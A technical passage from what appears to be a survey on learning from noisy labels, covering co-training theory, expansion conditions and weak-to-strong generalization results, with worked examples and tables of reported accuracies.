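| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.2 | 95.71 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 | 83.17 | 73.79 |

The noise-blind student did best on every set except the one with the worst labels. DINOv2 was trained on far more images than CIFAR contains, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of good features than for ignoring noise. It is more telling that the student lost only three points when the share of wrong labels rose from 9% to 40%.

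Label noise does much more harm to a network that learns its features from the noisy labels. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), an eight-layer network scored 85.1% when trained with log loss on the aggregate labels and 61.8% when trained on the worst ones. Generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between log loss and absolute error, raised the 61.8% to 75.3%.

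Zhu and colleagues also estimated the relative signal strength for the worst label set by fitting one classifier to the clean labels and another to the noisy ones, then comparing their probabilities. Although 40% of the labels are wrong, they estimated that at most 4% of the images have no signal. On nearly all the others, the correct class remains the most likely label, even though the chance of an error varies from image to image.

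## When the supervisor and the student see different evidence

The annotators of CIFAR-10N labeled the same photographs that the networks were trained on, so the networks could learn whatever misled the annotators. But if a supervisor's mistakes come from evidence that the student never sees and can't infer, they look random to the student even though each one has a cause. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) builds a learning method on this idea, and its model is the clearest case in which the independence condition holds.

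### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell wanted a program to find the home pages of university courses. The program can judge a page by the words on it, X₁, or by the words in links to it from other pages, X₂. Each is a view, meaning a part of the evidence that one party can see.

The model has two assumptions. The first is that either view alone determines the class, so a learner with enough correct labels could use just one of them. The second is that the views are independent given the class, so among course pages, the words on a page carry no information about the words in the links to it, and the same is true among other pages.

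Suppose the supervisor is a rule h that reads only the page, and the student reads only the links. The noisy label is then Ỹ = h(X₁). For either class y and any link text x₂,

P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = y, X₂ = x₂) = P(h(X₁) = 1 | Y = y, X₂ = x₂) = P(h(X₁) = 1 | Y = y).

The first step substitutes the definition of the label, and the second uses the independence of the views. The result does not depend on x₂, so the supervisor's errors are class-conditional noise for this student. The rule h can be deterministic, making the same mistake on the same page every time, because the student's input does not identify the page.

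The views have to be independent within each class, and independence overall is not enough. *Paper 3 Quiz* (2008), a course quiz on Blum and Mitchell's paper, gives a case where X₁ and X₂ each take the values 0, 1 and 2. All nine combinations are equally common, so the views are independent overall. But an example is positive if exactly one of the two values is 1, so among positives, X₂ = 1 rules out X₁ = 1.

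Now suppose a supervisor marks an example positive whenever X₁ = 1. It marks half of the positives and a fifth of the negatives, so J is 0.3, which would be enough for the student to learn the true ranking if the noise were class-conditional. But if the student sees only X₂, it learns nothing about the ranking, because a third of the labels are positive at every value of X₂. Yet examples with X₂ = 1 are twice as likely to be truly positive as the rest.

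### Boosting a weak predictor

When the condition does hold, the supervisor can be very poor. Blum and Mitchell call a predictor weakly useful if, for some ε that is not vanishingly small,

- it marks at least a share ε of all examples positive;
- the examples it marks positive are more likely to be positive than the average example, by at least ε.

They prove that such a predictor on one view, together with unlabelled examples, is enough to learn an accurate classifier on the other view. The theorem requires the views to be independent and the second view's family of rules to be efficiently learnable under symmetric label noise. Kearns showed that this includes every family learnable from statistical queries.

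One of their examples of a weakly useful predictor is the word "handouts". Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pages are course pages, and that the word appears on 50 pages, of which 30 are course pages. A rule that marks exactly those 50 pages positive misses 170 of the 200 course pages, so ρ+ is 0.85. It wrongly marks 20 of the other 800, so ρ− is 0.025. The sum is 0.875, which is below one. In the notation used earlier, where π̃ is the share of examples marked positive and α the share of those marks that are wrong,

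J = π̃(1 − α − π) / (π(1 − π)).

Here J is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.16 = 0.125. For any weakly useful predictor, π̃ and 1 − α − π are both at least ε, and π(1 − π) is at most 1/4, so J is at least 4ε².

A student that learns the noisy probabilities from the links will give every course page 0.15 and every other page 0.025. These probabilities rank the pages perfectly, even though the supervisor found only 15% of the course pages. A cutoff of 0.05, the share of positive labels, separates the classes exactly. However, the number of labels needed grows as 1/J², and J is 0.15 − 0.025 = 0.125 here, so the student needs roughly 64 times as many labels as it would if they were all correct.

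### Making unequal flip rates equal

The theorem relies on methods for symmetric noise, and flip rates of 0.85 and 0.025 are far from symmetric. Blum and Mitchell's solution is to add more errors. If ρ+ is the larger rate, the student changes each negative label to positive with probability

(ρ+ − ρ−) / (1 + ρ+ − ρ−).

Changing some negative labels to positive corrects some missed positives and introduces errors among the correctly labelled negatives, until both rates equal ρ+/(1 + ρ+ − ρ−). With rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the student changes 23% of the negative labels, and both rates become 0.31. If ρ− is the larger rate, the student changes positive labels instead. The common rate is below one half whenever the original rates sum to less than one, so Angluin and Laird's method of counting disagreements applies.

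The extra errors weaken the signal. Under symmetric noise, its strength is 1 − 2q, which here equals J/(1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|). Scott and Zhang square this factor when they weight labels from different supervisors. The strength is 0.38 for rates of 0.4 and 0.1, and only 0.07 for the "handouts" rule.

The rates are usually unknown, so the student tries every possible number of label changes. It changes no labels, then one random positive label, then two, and so on up to all of them, and then does the same for the negative labels. It trains a classifier on each version and compares the classifiers on a separate set of noisy labels. Blum and Mitchell compare them by balanced error, because the classifier with the lowest ordinary error can be the wrong one. For example, if the supervisor misses two thirds of positives and makes no other mistakes, a rule that rejects everything disagrees with half as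 many labels as the true rule does.

Even balanced error needs a reasonable number of examples of each class. If every example belongs to one class, the noisy labels can't show which class it is, as with the diagram answers earlier.

None of this is necessary for a student that only has to rank and is flexible enough to learn η̃.

### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. People had sorted the pages by hand, and 22% were course home pages. In each of five trials, the researchers set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the learner labels for only 12 others (3 course pages and 9 non-course pages).

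They trained one classifier on the words on these 12 pages and another on the words in the links to them. Both used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats words as independent of each other given the class. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier looked through a pool of 75 unlabelled pages and chose the one it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. These pages joined the training set with the labels it had given them, and both classifiers trained again. A combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the two views. The average error rates on test pages, in per cent, were:

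| Evidence used | 12 labelled pages only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Words in the links | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Both | 11.1 | 5.0 |

Co-training halved the error of both the page classifier and the combined classifier. The link classifier barely improved. Blum and Mitchell suggest this may be because links contain too few words to express a good rule.

The experiment tests the theorem only loosely, because each classifier trained on its own guesses as well as the other's, and its own errors are exactly the kind that its input can predict. Selecting confident cases is less of a problem. The page classifier's confidence depends only on the words on the page, so if the views are independent, the course pages it picks have the same mix of links as course pages in general. The experiment covered only one task with five random splits, and the results were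 sensitive to how many positive and negative pages each classifier added per round.

### Hiding a misleading cue

Web pages already have two views. For other tasks, withholding part of the evidence from the student can create a second view, as in the earlier example of converting fractions to decimals.

Suppose a supervisor grades answers to history questions and is too easily impressed by references. A fifth of the wrong answers cite a book that doesn't exist, and no correct answer does. The supervisor marks as correct 80% of the correct answers, 90% of the wrong answers that cite an invented book, and 10% of the other wrong answers. Assume that the rest of an answer's text is enough to tell whether the answer is correct.

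| Kind of answer | Share of its class | η̃ if the student sees the reference | η̃ if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, invented reference | 20% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Wrong, no invented reference | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A student that sees the references will rank wrong answers with invented references above right answers. Its AUC is 0.80, because a right answer outscores only four fifths of the wrong ones, and more data won't improve it. This is hardly better than the AUC of the supervisor's own marks, 0.77.

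Now suppose someone removes the references before the student reads the answers, and within each class the remaining text is unrelated to them. The student can no longer tell the two kinds of wrong answer apart, so given what it sees, both have the average flip rate, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The noise is now class-conditional, with flip rates of 0.2 for right answers and 0.26 for wrong ones, and the student's AUC is 1.

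Hiding a cue from the student also removes information. With correct labels, an invented reference would be a sure sign of a wrong answer, but a student that can't see the references can't use that sign. It recovers only the best ranking available from what it can see. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under class-conditional noise with J above zero, the best trade-off between true and false positives is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones.

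The cost is easy to see if the remaining text no longer settles the matter. Say that the best ranking from the text alone has an AUC of 0.85, and that the references are still unrelated to the text within a class. These are the AUCs with unlimited data:

| Student's evidence | Labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text and references | noisy | 0.68 |
| Text only | noisy | 0.85 |
| Text only | clean | 0.85 |
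| Text and references | clean | 0.88 |

With these noisy labels, the student does much better without the references. If the supervisor had handled the references sensibly, removing them would have made the student worse.

### When the remaining evidence gives the cue away

Removing the references doesn't guarantee independence, because the remaining text may still show which answers had them. Let c be the chance that a wrong answer with a given text originally had an invented reference. The noisy probability for that answer is then 0.1 + 0.8c instead of 0.26. If the text still contains the phrase "as the book cited above proves", c may be close to 1. If c exceeds 0.875, the noisy probability is above 0.8 and the wrong answer again outranks the right ones.

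A weaker clue does less harm when every text shows whether the answer is right. Suppose half the wrong answers are long, and invented references appear in 36% of the long ones and 4% of the short ones. The noisy probabilities are then 0.39 for long wrong answers and 0.13 for short ones. The noise is not class-conditional, but both values are well below 0.8, so the ranking is still correct.

For ambiguous texts, the same clue can reverse the order. The noisy probability is now 0.8η + (1 − η)(0.1 + 0.8c). A long answer that is 30% likely to be right has a noisy probability of 0.51, which is higher than the 0.40 for a short answer that is 40% likely to be right.

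The supervisor may also have weaknesses that nobody has noticed. If it favours formal prose as well as references, its errors will still depend on the student's input after the references are removed.

Someone with a checked sample can look for such leaks by running a version of Chen and colleagues' test, which trains a model to predict from the remaining text which wrong answers the supervisor accepted. Even if the model does no better than guessing on held-out answers, a stronger student might still find a pattern it missed.

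### Doubts about independence

Blum and Mitchell at first found it somewhat plausible that the words on a page and the words in links to it are independent given the page's class, since different people write them. They then said their theorem could be read as showing why the assumption is "perhaps not really so plausible after all".

Their reason is that the assumption makes the problem almost too easy. We can draw a dot for every possible page text and every possible link text, and connect two dots if that combination occurs. If the views are independent given the class and each determines it, every course-page text connects to every course-link text and no line connects the two classes, so the drawing has exactly two separate pieces. Anyone with enough unlabelled pages could therefore find the two classes without any labels, and would need the weak predictor only to tell which piece is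 which.

On real pages, the two views can be correlated even within a class. A chemistry course, for example, has chemistry words on its page and probably in the links to it. If the supervisor recognises computing courses more reliably than chemistry courses, a student that reads the links can learn the same bias.

Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, measured the dependence on the same web-page task. Within each class, they trained classifiers to predict each feature of one view from all of the other view, and compared their accuracy with always guessing the feature's most common value. The largest gain was about 15 percentage points, so the views are not independent within each class. Classifiers trained on either view with the full set of labels were at least 88% accurate. Du and colleagues consider both departures from the ideal small enough to explain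 why co-training works on this task.

The test can also miss dependence. If a word appears on 2% of course pages overall but on 40% of those whose links mention chemistry, the best guess in both cases is that the word is absent, so the measured gain is zero.

In the same study, Du and colleagues randomly split the features of each of 30 standard data sets into two views, 20 times per data set. Co-training clearly beat training on the few labelled examples alone in only 137 of the 600 splits. They also found that both assumptions are hard to check with a small labelled set, which is what people who want to use co-training usually have.

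Blum and Mitchell suggested other sources of separate views, such as the picture and sound of a television broadcast, or the camera and sonar of a robot. Using different sensors makes independence more plausible, but the sensors can still fail together. At an outdoor rally, for example, a crowd may hide a speaker's face and drown out the voice.

Some processes can generate data in which the two views are exactly independent given the class. In a stochastic context-free grammar, which builds sentences by expanding categories at random, the words inside a phrase are independent of the words around it once the phrase's category is known. Under this independence, agreement between classifiers on the two views is informative for the same reason as agreement between several labellers. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester prove an error bound in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that justifies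 training two classifiers to agree on unlabelled examples.

### Views that sometimes disagree

The other assumption, that each view determines the class, is easier to relax. Suppose the page and the links sometimes indicate different classes, but are otherwise independent. Blum and Mitchell show that labels from the page are still class-conditional noise for the class that the links indicate, with J multiplied by

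(p₁₁p₀₀ − p₀₁p₁₀) / ((p₁₁ + p₀₁)(p₁₀ + p₀₀)).

Here p₁₀ is the share of examples where the page indicates a positive and the links indicate a negative, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If both views indicate a positive for 40% of examples, both indicate a negative for 40%, and they disagree in each direction for 10%, the factor is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The student then needs less than three times as many labels, even though the views disagree on a fifth of pages.

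Blanchard and colleagues drop the assumption and let η take any value between 0 and 1 given the student's view. The proof that the noise is class-conditional doesn't use the dropped assumption. They assume instead that the classes are mutually irreducible in the second view. Learning the ranking doesn't require this, but it lets them estimate the flip rates and so learn the best decision boundary from unlabelled data and a weakly useful predictor.

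### From independence to expansion

In 2002, Steven Abney proposed a weaker condition on the views, called weak dependence. Among positives, knowing that the first view falls in some set may make a set of values in the second view less likely, but never by more than a fixed factor. Suppose also that each view determines the class and the supervisor never labels a negative as positive. Then every kind of positive gets some positive labels and no negative gets any, so the student still ranks all positives above all negatives, even though the flip rate varies among positives. This guarantee no longer holds if the supervisor labels some negatives as positive.

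Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, go further. Suppose each of two classifiers recognises some of the positives and has no opinion about the rest. The positives are ε-expanding if, whatever the classifiers recognise,

P(exactly one recognises it) ≥ ε · min(P(both do), P(neither does)).

All the probabilities here are over positive examples only. The condition ensures that there are always some examples that one classifier can label to train the other, so co-training doesn't stall before the two have covered nearly everything.

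Expansion allows the views to be strongly dependent. For example, suppose the positives fall into 100 equally common clusters in each view, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other, rather than with all 100 as it would under independence. The positives still expand if the network of connections between clusters is well mixed.

This is enough for repeated co-training but not for a noise-blind student that trains once. Suppose a supervisor recognises 10 of the 100 positive clusters in its view and makes no false positives. Its positive labels reach at most 30 clusters in the student's view. The student scores the other 70 zero, the same as the negatives, so its AUC is at most 0.65. Under independence, every positive cluster would have positive labels on 10% of its examples, and the AUC would be 1.

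In Balcan and colleagues' method, the student passes its new confident labels back to the first view, and the two classifiers take turns until they have covered nearly all the positives. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε. The proof requires that neither classifier is ever confident and wrong, which is a much stronger requirement than tolerating random errors. When the positive region is a rectangle, a learner that accepts only the smallest rectangle containing the positives it has seen meets this requirement.

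They simulated what happens when the views don't match perfectly, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view and letting 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the connections join clusters of different classes. Confident labels first spread through the positives, and accuracy rose. But some labels crossed into the negatives and spread there in the same way. Accuracy began to fall roughly when the share of positives covered and the share of negatives wrongly covered added up to one, so someone using this method has to know when to stop.

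*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) points out that when the two views are identical, the problem reduces to learning from a single view. Lang and colleagues developed a form of expansion that does not need separate views and includes Blum and Mitchell's independent views as a special case.

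## When the supervisor labels from the same input as the student

Most weak-to-strong experiments have only one view, because the large model trains on the same texts that the small one labelled.

Once trained, the small model is a fixed function. If g(x) is the label it gives to input x, then

η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X = x) = g(x),

which is 0 or 1 for every input. Such a supervisor can meet the independence condition only in trivial ways. If the input determines the class, the condition requires g to take a single value on all positives and a single value on all negatives. The supervisor must then be always right, be always wrong, or give every example the same label.

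A noise-blind student that learned η̃ exactly would copy every label, including the wrong ones, and recover none of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Soft labels don't change this. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained students on the supervisor's probability p(x) instead of its hard label. Log loss is then lowest when the student outputs p(x), so the ideal student copies the supervisor's ranking. Drawing each label at random, positive with probability p(x), gives the same result because η̃(x) is again p(x).

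Yet students often beat such supervisors. Class-conditional noise cannot explain this, so something must be keeping the student from learning η̃. Lang and colleagues make a similar objection to the whole theory of noisy labels. They argue that the supervisor in this setting gets the same inputs wrong every time, rather than having its labels corrupted by a random process.

The objection is right about an ideal student but too strong for a real one, which may not be able to predict the supervisor's errors from the data and training it gets. For example, a supervisor might give the wrong label whenever a cryptographic hash of the text, a scrambled number computed from it, begins with a 7. The text determines every error, but no practical student could learn the rule, so the errors would average out as random errors do.

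### The gains that Burns and colleagues measured

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested three kinds of task: 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model has to find the best first move, and the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of several responses people prefer. With ordinary training on the supervisor's labels, the results were:

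| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | falls |
| Reward-model data | about 10%, almost never over 20% | little improvement |

Reward-model accuracy is the share of response pairs that the model puts in the preferred order. This makes reward modeling the task most like ranking, and it showed the smallest gains. The other two tasks are scored by how often the student's answer is right, which is less informative about its ranking.

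The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 70% of examples, but these students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

A similar gain appeared with images. AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled 40,000 photographs. Burns and colleagues used those labels to train a linear classifier on the fixed features of a stronger network that had never seen any image labels. The linear classifier reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Students in the language tasks may have already learned the answers from human text during pretraining, but this student had not.

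### Making the errors easier or harder to predict

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the errors directly. They trained linear classifiers on only the first k internal features of a mid-sized model, using SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers. A classifier with more features can exactly reproduce one with fewer, so the student could always imitate the supervisor. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labelled examples, then used them to label another 13,000 for the students.

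| Labels given to the student | Can the student predict the errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of a classifier with fewer features | yes | little or no gain over the supervisor |
| Correct labels with random flips, at the same error rate | no | accuracy well above that of the labels |
| Verdicts of a 300-feature classifier, plus random flips | only the classifier's own errors | accuracy close to that of the 300-feature classifier |

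In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. The algebra of symmetric noise gives the same result. Flipping a supervisor's verdicts g(x) at a rate q changes η̃(x) to q + (1 − 2q)g(x), so a student that averages out the flips learns g, including its mistakes. This also explains why the student did not improve when the team added random noise to a weak model's labels, hoping to make imitation harder.

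In a second experiment, the team kept the error rate fixed and changed which examples were wrong. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the examples where a strong model was least confident or most confidently correct. The student's performance varied greatly between these cases. Students learned the pattern of errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

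The third experiment added the supervisor's verdict to the prompt ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect"), which made the supervisor trivial to imitate. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

Burns and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from the success with random errors. They point out that it is easy to choose errors a student will overcome, and that random flips are very unlike the mistakes human supervisors make. A model pretrained on human writing may be especially good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. The students in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models, so the results may overstate how well people could supervise stronger systems.

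### Wrong labels surrounded by correct ones

Lang and colleagues explain the gains by how the errors are spread among similar inputs. Suppose 1,000 positive film reviews consist of 200 groups of five paraphrases. The supervisor mislabels one review in each group because that version lacks a word the supervisor relies on. If the student makes the same prediction for all five paraphrases, it can match the wrong label only by contradicting the four correct ones, so the prediction that best fits the supervisor's labels is the true one in every group.

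This student treats all paraphrases in a group alike and ignores their wording. Within each group, one label in five is wrong, so the supervisor's fixed errors have the same effect on the student as random flips at a rate of 0.2. The result is the same as if part of the input had been hidden from the student.

The same number of errors can be harmless or permanent, depending on how they are spread across the groups. If the supervisor mislabelled all five reviews in 40 of the groups and none in the other 160, it would still be wrong on 20% of reviews, but the student would copy every mistake.

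The formal condition is called expansion. It considers sets of correctly labelled examples that the student also gets right. Any such set that is large enough must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled examples. If the set makes up a share s of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must make up more than c · s of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student treats all neighbours alike, then under some further conditions its error rate within a class is at most

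d + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class and d is the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor. When each group contains one wrong label, α and d are both 0.2 and c is almost 1, so the bound is about 10%. (The student's actual error is zero.) When the wrong labels fill whole groups, c and d are zero and the bound is 20%, which is no better than the supervisor. A further term allows for students that treat most neighbours alike, but not all.

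Expansion is a weaker assumption than independence because it allows the share of wrong labels to differ from group to group. If the input determines the class and fewer than half the labels in each group are wrong, the noisy labels preserve both the boundary and the ranking, for the same reason as under instance-dependent noise.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. Their supervisor was a crude rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", chose whichever was more common, and gave no label in case of a tie. The student was a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained sentence model, and paraphrases served as neighbours. These are the results for the reviews that the rule labelled, with the student's error taken from the worst of five runs:

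| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted which class would improve. But a student with a misplaced cutoff would also make fewer errors on negatives and slightly more on positives. Under class-conditional noise, flip rates of 0.33 and 0.11 would move the cutoff on η from 0.5 to about 0.70, so the shifted cutoff could explain part of the asymmetry. Measuring AUC would help separate the two explanations.

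The student also classified reviews the rule had skipped. It was wrong on 16% of the negatives and 29% of the positives, which is much better than guessing.

This result depends on the choice of student. A student that represents a review only by its word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then fit the labels perfectly, copy every error and learn nothing about the remaining reviews. Expansion explains what happens if a student treats paraphrases alike, but the explanation assumes that pretraining produces such students. Checking for expansion also requires correct labels, and the team could only search heuristically for the worst-case sets.

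### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the gain to the student's failure to fit its labels. They call the average squared difference between student and supervisor the misfit, and prove that

student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − misfit.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Each possible predictor is a point, and the squared distance between two points measures how much the predictors differ on average. The student can reach only some of these points, and training with squared loss takes it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the reachable points form a flat surface that contains the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle. The supervisor's squared distance from the truth then equals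 the student's squared distance from the truth plus the misfit, which is the squared distance between student and supervisor. If the reachable points form some other convex set containing the truth, the angle can be wider, and the student's squared distance from the truth is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

Nothing in the theorem requires the supervisor and student to see the same input, so it also covers class-conditional noise. Take equally common, clear-cut classes and flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1. The supervisor is wrong on a quarter of examples, so its squared error is 0.25. A student that learns η̃ outputs 0.6 for positives and 0.1 for negatives:

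| Quantity | Positives | Negatives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Misfit, η̃(1 − η̃) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.165 |
| Student's squared error | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.085 |

The gain is 0.165, exactly equal to the misfit. The student ranks the examples perfectly but still has a squared error of 0.085, because squared error penalizes distorted probabilities and AUC depends only on the ranking. A guaranteed improvement in squared error therefore guarantees nothing about the order of examples.

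Charikar and colleagues checked their result by predicting molecular properties such as solubility. The student was a linear model on the features of a large pretrained network, and the supervisors used much smaller networks. In plots, the gain tracked the misfit closely, though the theorem did not hold exactly. On one dataset, with eight supervisors of different sizes, the predicted student error (the supervisor's error minus the misfit) ranged from 0.90 to 1.20. The student's true error was higher in every case, from 1.07 to 1.24, which can happen when data is limited or the student cannot express the truth exactly. The supervisor with the lowest predicted student error still produced the best student.

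If the student has worse features than its supervisor, their disagreement reflects a loss of accuracy for the student instead of a gain. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, the size of the disagreement matched the student's loss. A larger network could also be the weaker model if it had too little pretraining data to learn good features. The size of the disagreement is therefore informative only if there is already reason to trust the student's features more than the supervisor's.

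The original theorem covers squared loss and numerical predictions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to other losses, including the log loss used in classification. Large networks don't generally form a convex set, so the paper also considers students that mix the predictions of k strong models. The result for these students has an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

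### Which errors the student keeps

In the geometric picture, the student learns the part of the supervisor's error that it can express and drops the rest. If the student can also express the truth, a supervisor with a squared error of 0.09, of which the student can express only 0.01, is therefore a better teacher than one with a squared error of 0.05 that the student can express in full.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* develops this into a theory of how to choose among supervisors. It treats the student's training as a linear operation on the labels, which covers linear classifiers on fixed features trained with squared loss, with or without a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent stopped at a set time. Supervisors are compared by the error left after this operation. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3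 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest error lies in a direction the student can express.

Unlabelled data can't always show which situation holds, because a student's output may differ from its supervisor's either because the student leaves out an error or because it can't represent part of the truth. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' outputs and the trained students are all identical and only the truth differs. A student's misfit with the first supervisor is 1 in both worlds, but its squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one and 1 higher in the other. Without correct labels, no method can determine whether training helped. The number of correct labels needed to choose among several supervisors depends on the number of supervisors and how they differ, and need not grow with the number of features the student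 uses.

The theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, because that is not a linear operation on the labels. A large network can eventually learn almost any error in the labels, so only limits on its data or training can make it filter errors out.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

When label errors are random, a student's loss on held-out noisy labels shows when to stop training. If the errors are predictable, learning them also lowers that loss, so the loss can keep falling while the student gets worse.

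Burns and colleagues observed this damage when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single pass through the data. It had seen each example at most once, so it could not have been memorising repeated examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to correct labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping at the best moment according to the weak labels recovered only 5 points more than training to the end. The larger gain can't be obtained this way in practice without correct labels.

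*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can correct errors early and then lose the benefit. In its artificial data, each input contains some noise and two signals about its class, each of which is either easy or hard. The supervisor is a linear network, which can use only the easy signals, because each hard signal appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign and its effects cancel. In one simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had one of each. The supervisor was 85% accurate, as expected if it correctly labeled every input with an easy signal and guessed on the rest.

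The student, a two-layer network, can use both kinds of signal. It learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds, where the supervisor's labels are correct, and then applies them to inputs with only hard signals. Averaging could not achieve this, since half the labels on those inputs are wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student at some early point in training predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

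Further training can undo the correction. Once the student is confident, the correct labels barely change its weights, because its output already matches them. Each wrong label contradicts a confident output and pushes hard. Eventually these pushes outweigh the others and the student starts to unlearn the hard signals. The proof covers only the early phase, but simulations showed the later decline:

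| Weak labels | Student's accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| 75 | stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | nearly perfect early on, then deteriorates |

Another experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, some heavily dimmed to make them hard. With 500 labels, students trained for 300 passes did 1.4 points worse than the supervisor. They did 2.4 points better with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The trend fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because there were just five runs at each size and the results varied by up to four points.

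In theory, early stopping can produce a large gain. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed. For a particular family of targets, and with the right stopping time, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so making the supervisor's error ten times smaller makes the student's a hundred times smaller. Other stopping times give a smaller gain or none.

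Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as limiting training time. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) consider a supervisor and student that are the same kind of linear model, both trained until they fit their data exactly. The student still beats the supervisor if the number of weak labels is intermediate. With too few labels it learns too little of the truth, and with too many it can reproduce the supervisor, including its errors. In some cases where the student has more features than the supervisor but is still limited by how many it has, extra labels always help.

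Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that adding more labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

### What the student knew already

A large pretrained model may have learned how to do a task before it receives any of the supervisor's labels. The labels are then needed mainly to identify the task, and even poor labels can do this. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision works partly by drawing out such knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a similar mathematical account, in which a larger network uses its prior knowledge to query a weak network and then trains on the weak network's outputs.

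Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers on the models' internal features. The classifiers were 72% accurate on average with features from the original pretrained model and 78% with features from a model that had first trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on these faulty labels had therefore made the true distinction easier for a linear classifier to extract from the student's features, even though the student's own answers were less than 78% accurate.

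The confidence loss uses this prior knowledge. It replaces each label with a blend of the supervisor's probability and the student's own 0-or-1 prediction, with up to three quarters of the weight on the student, so the student is no longer noise-blind. If the supervisor's probability is 0.2 and the student predicts 1, the new target can be as high as 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The method also sets the threshold for the student's predictions so that half of each batch counts as positive, which builds in the knowledge that the classes are balanced.

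Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, provide a useful comparison because they also measured the students before training. The supervisors answered multiple-choice questions, and the students trained on those answers, on a filtered subset, or on correct answers. Average accuracies on five tests are in per cent:

| Supervisor | Student | Before training | All weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
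|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

"All weak labels" means a random selection from the unfiltered pool. Every student was far better than its supervisor before training on the weak labels, which makes the usual measure of success misleading. With unfiltered labels, OLMo2-13B recovers 83% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling but only 12% of the gap between its own starting point and the ceiling, so most of its apparent success came from pretraining.

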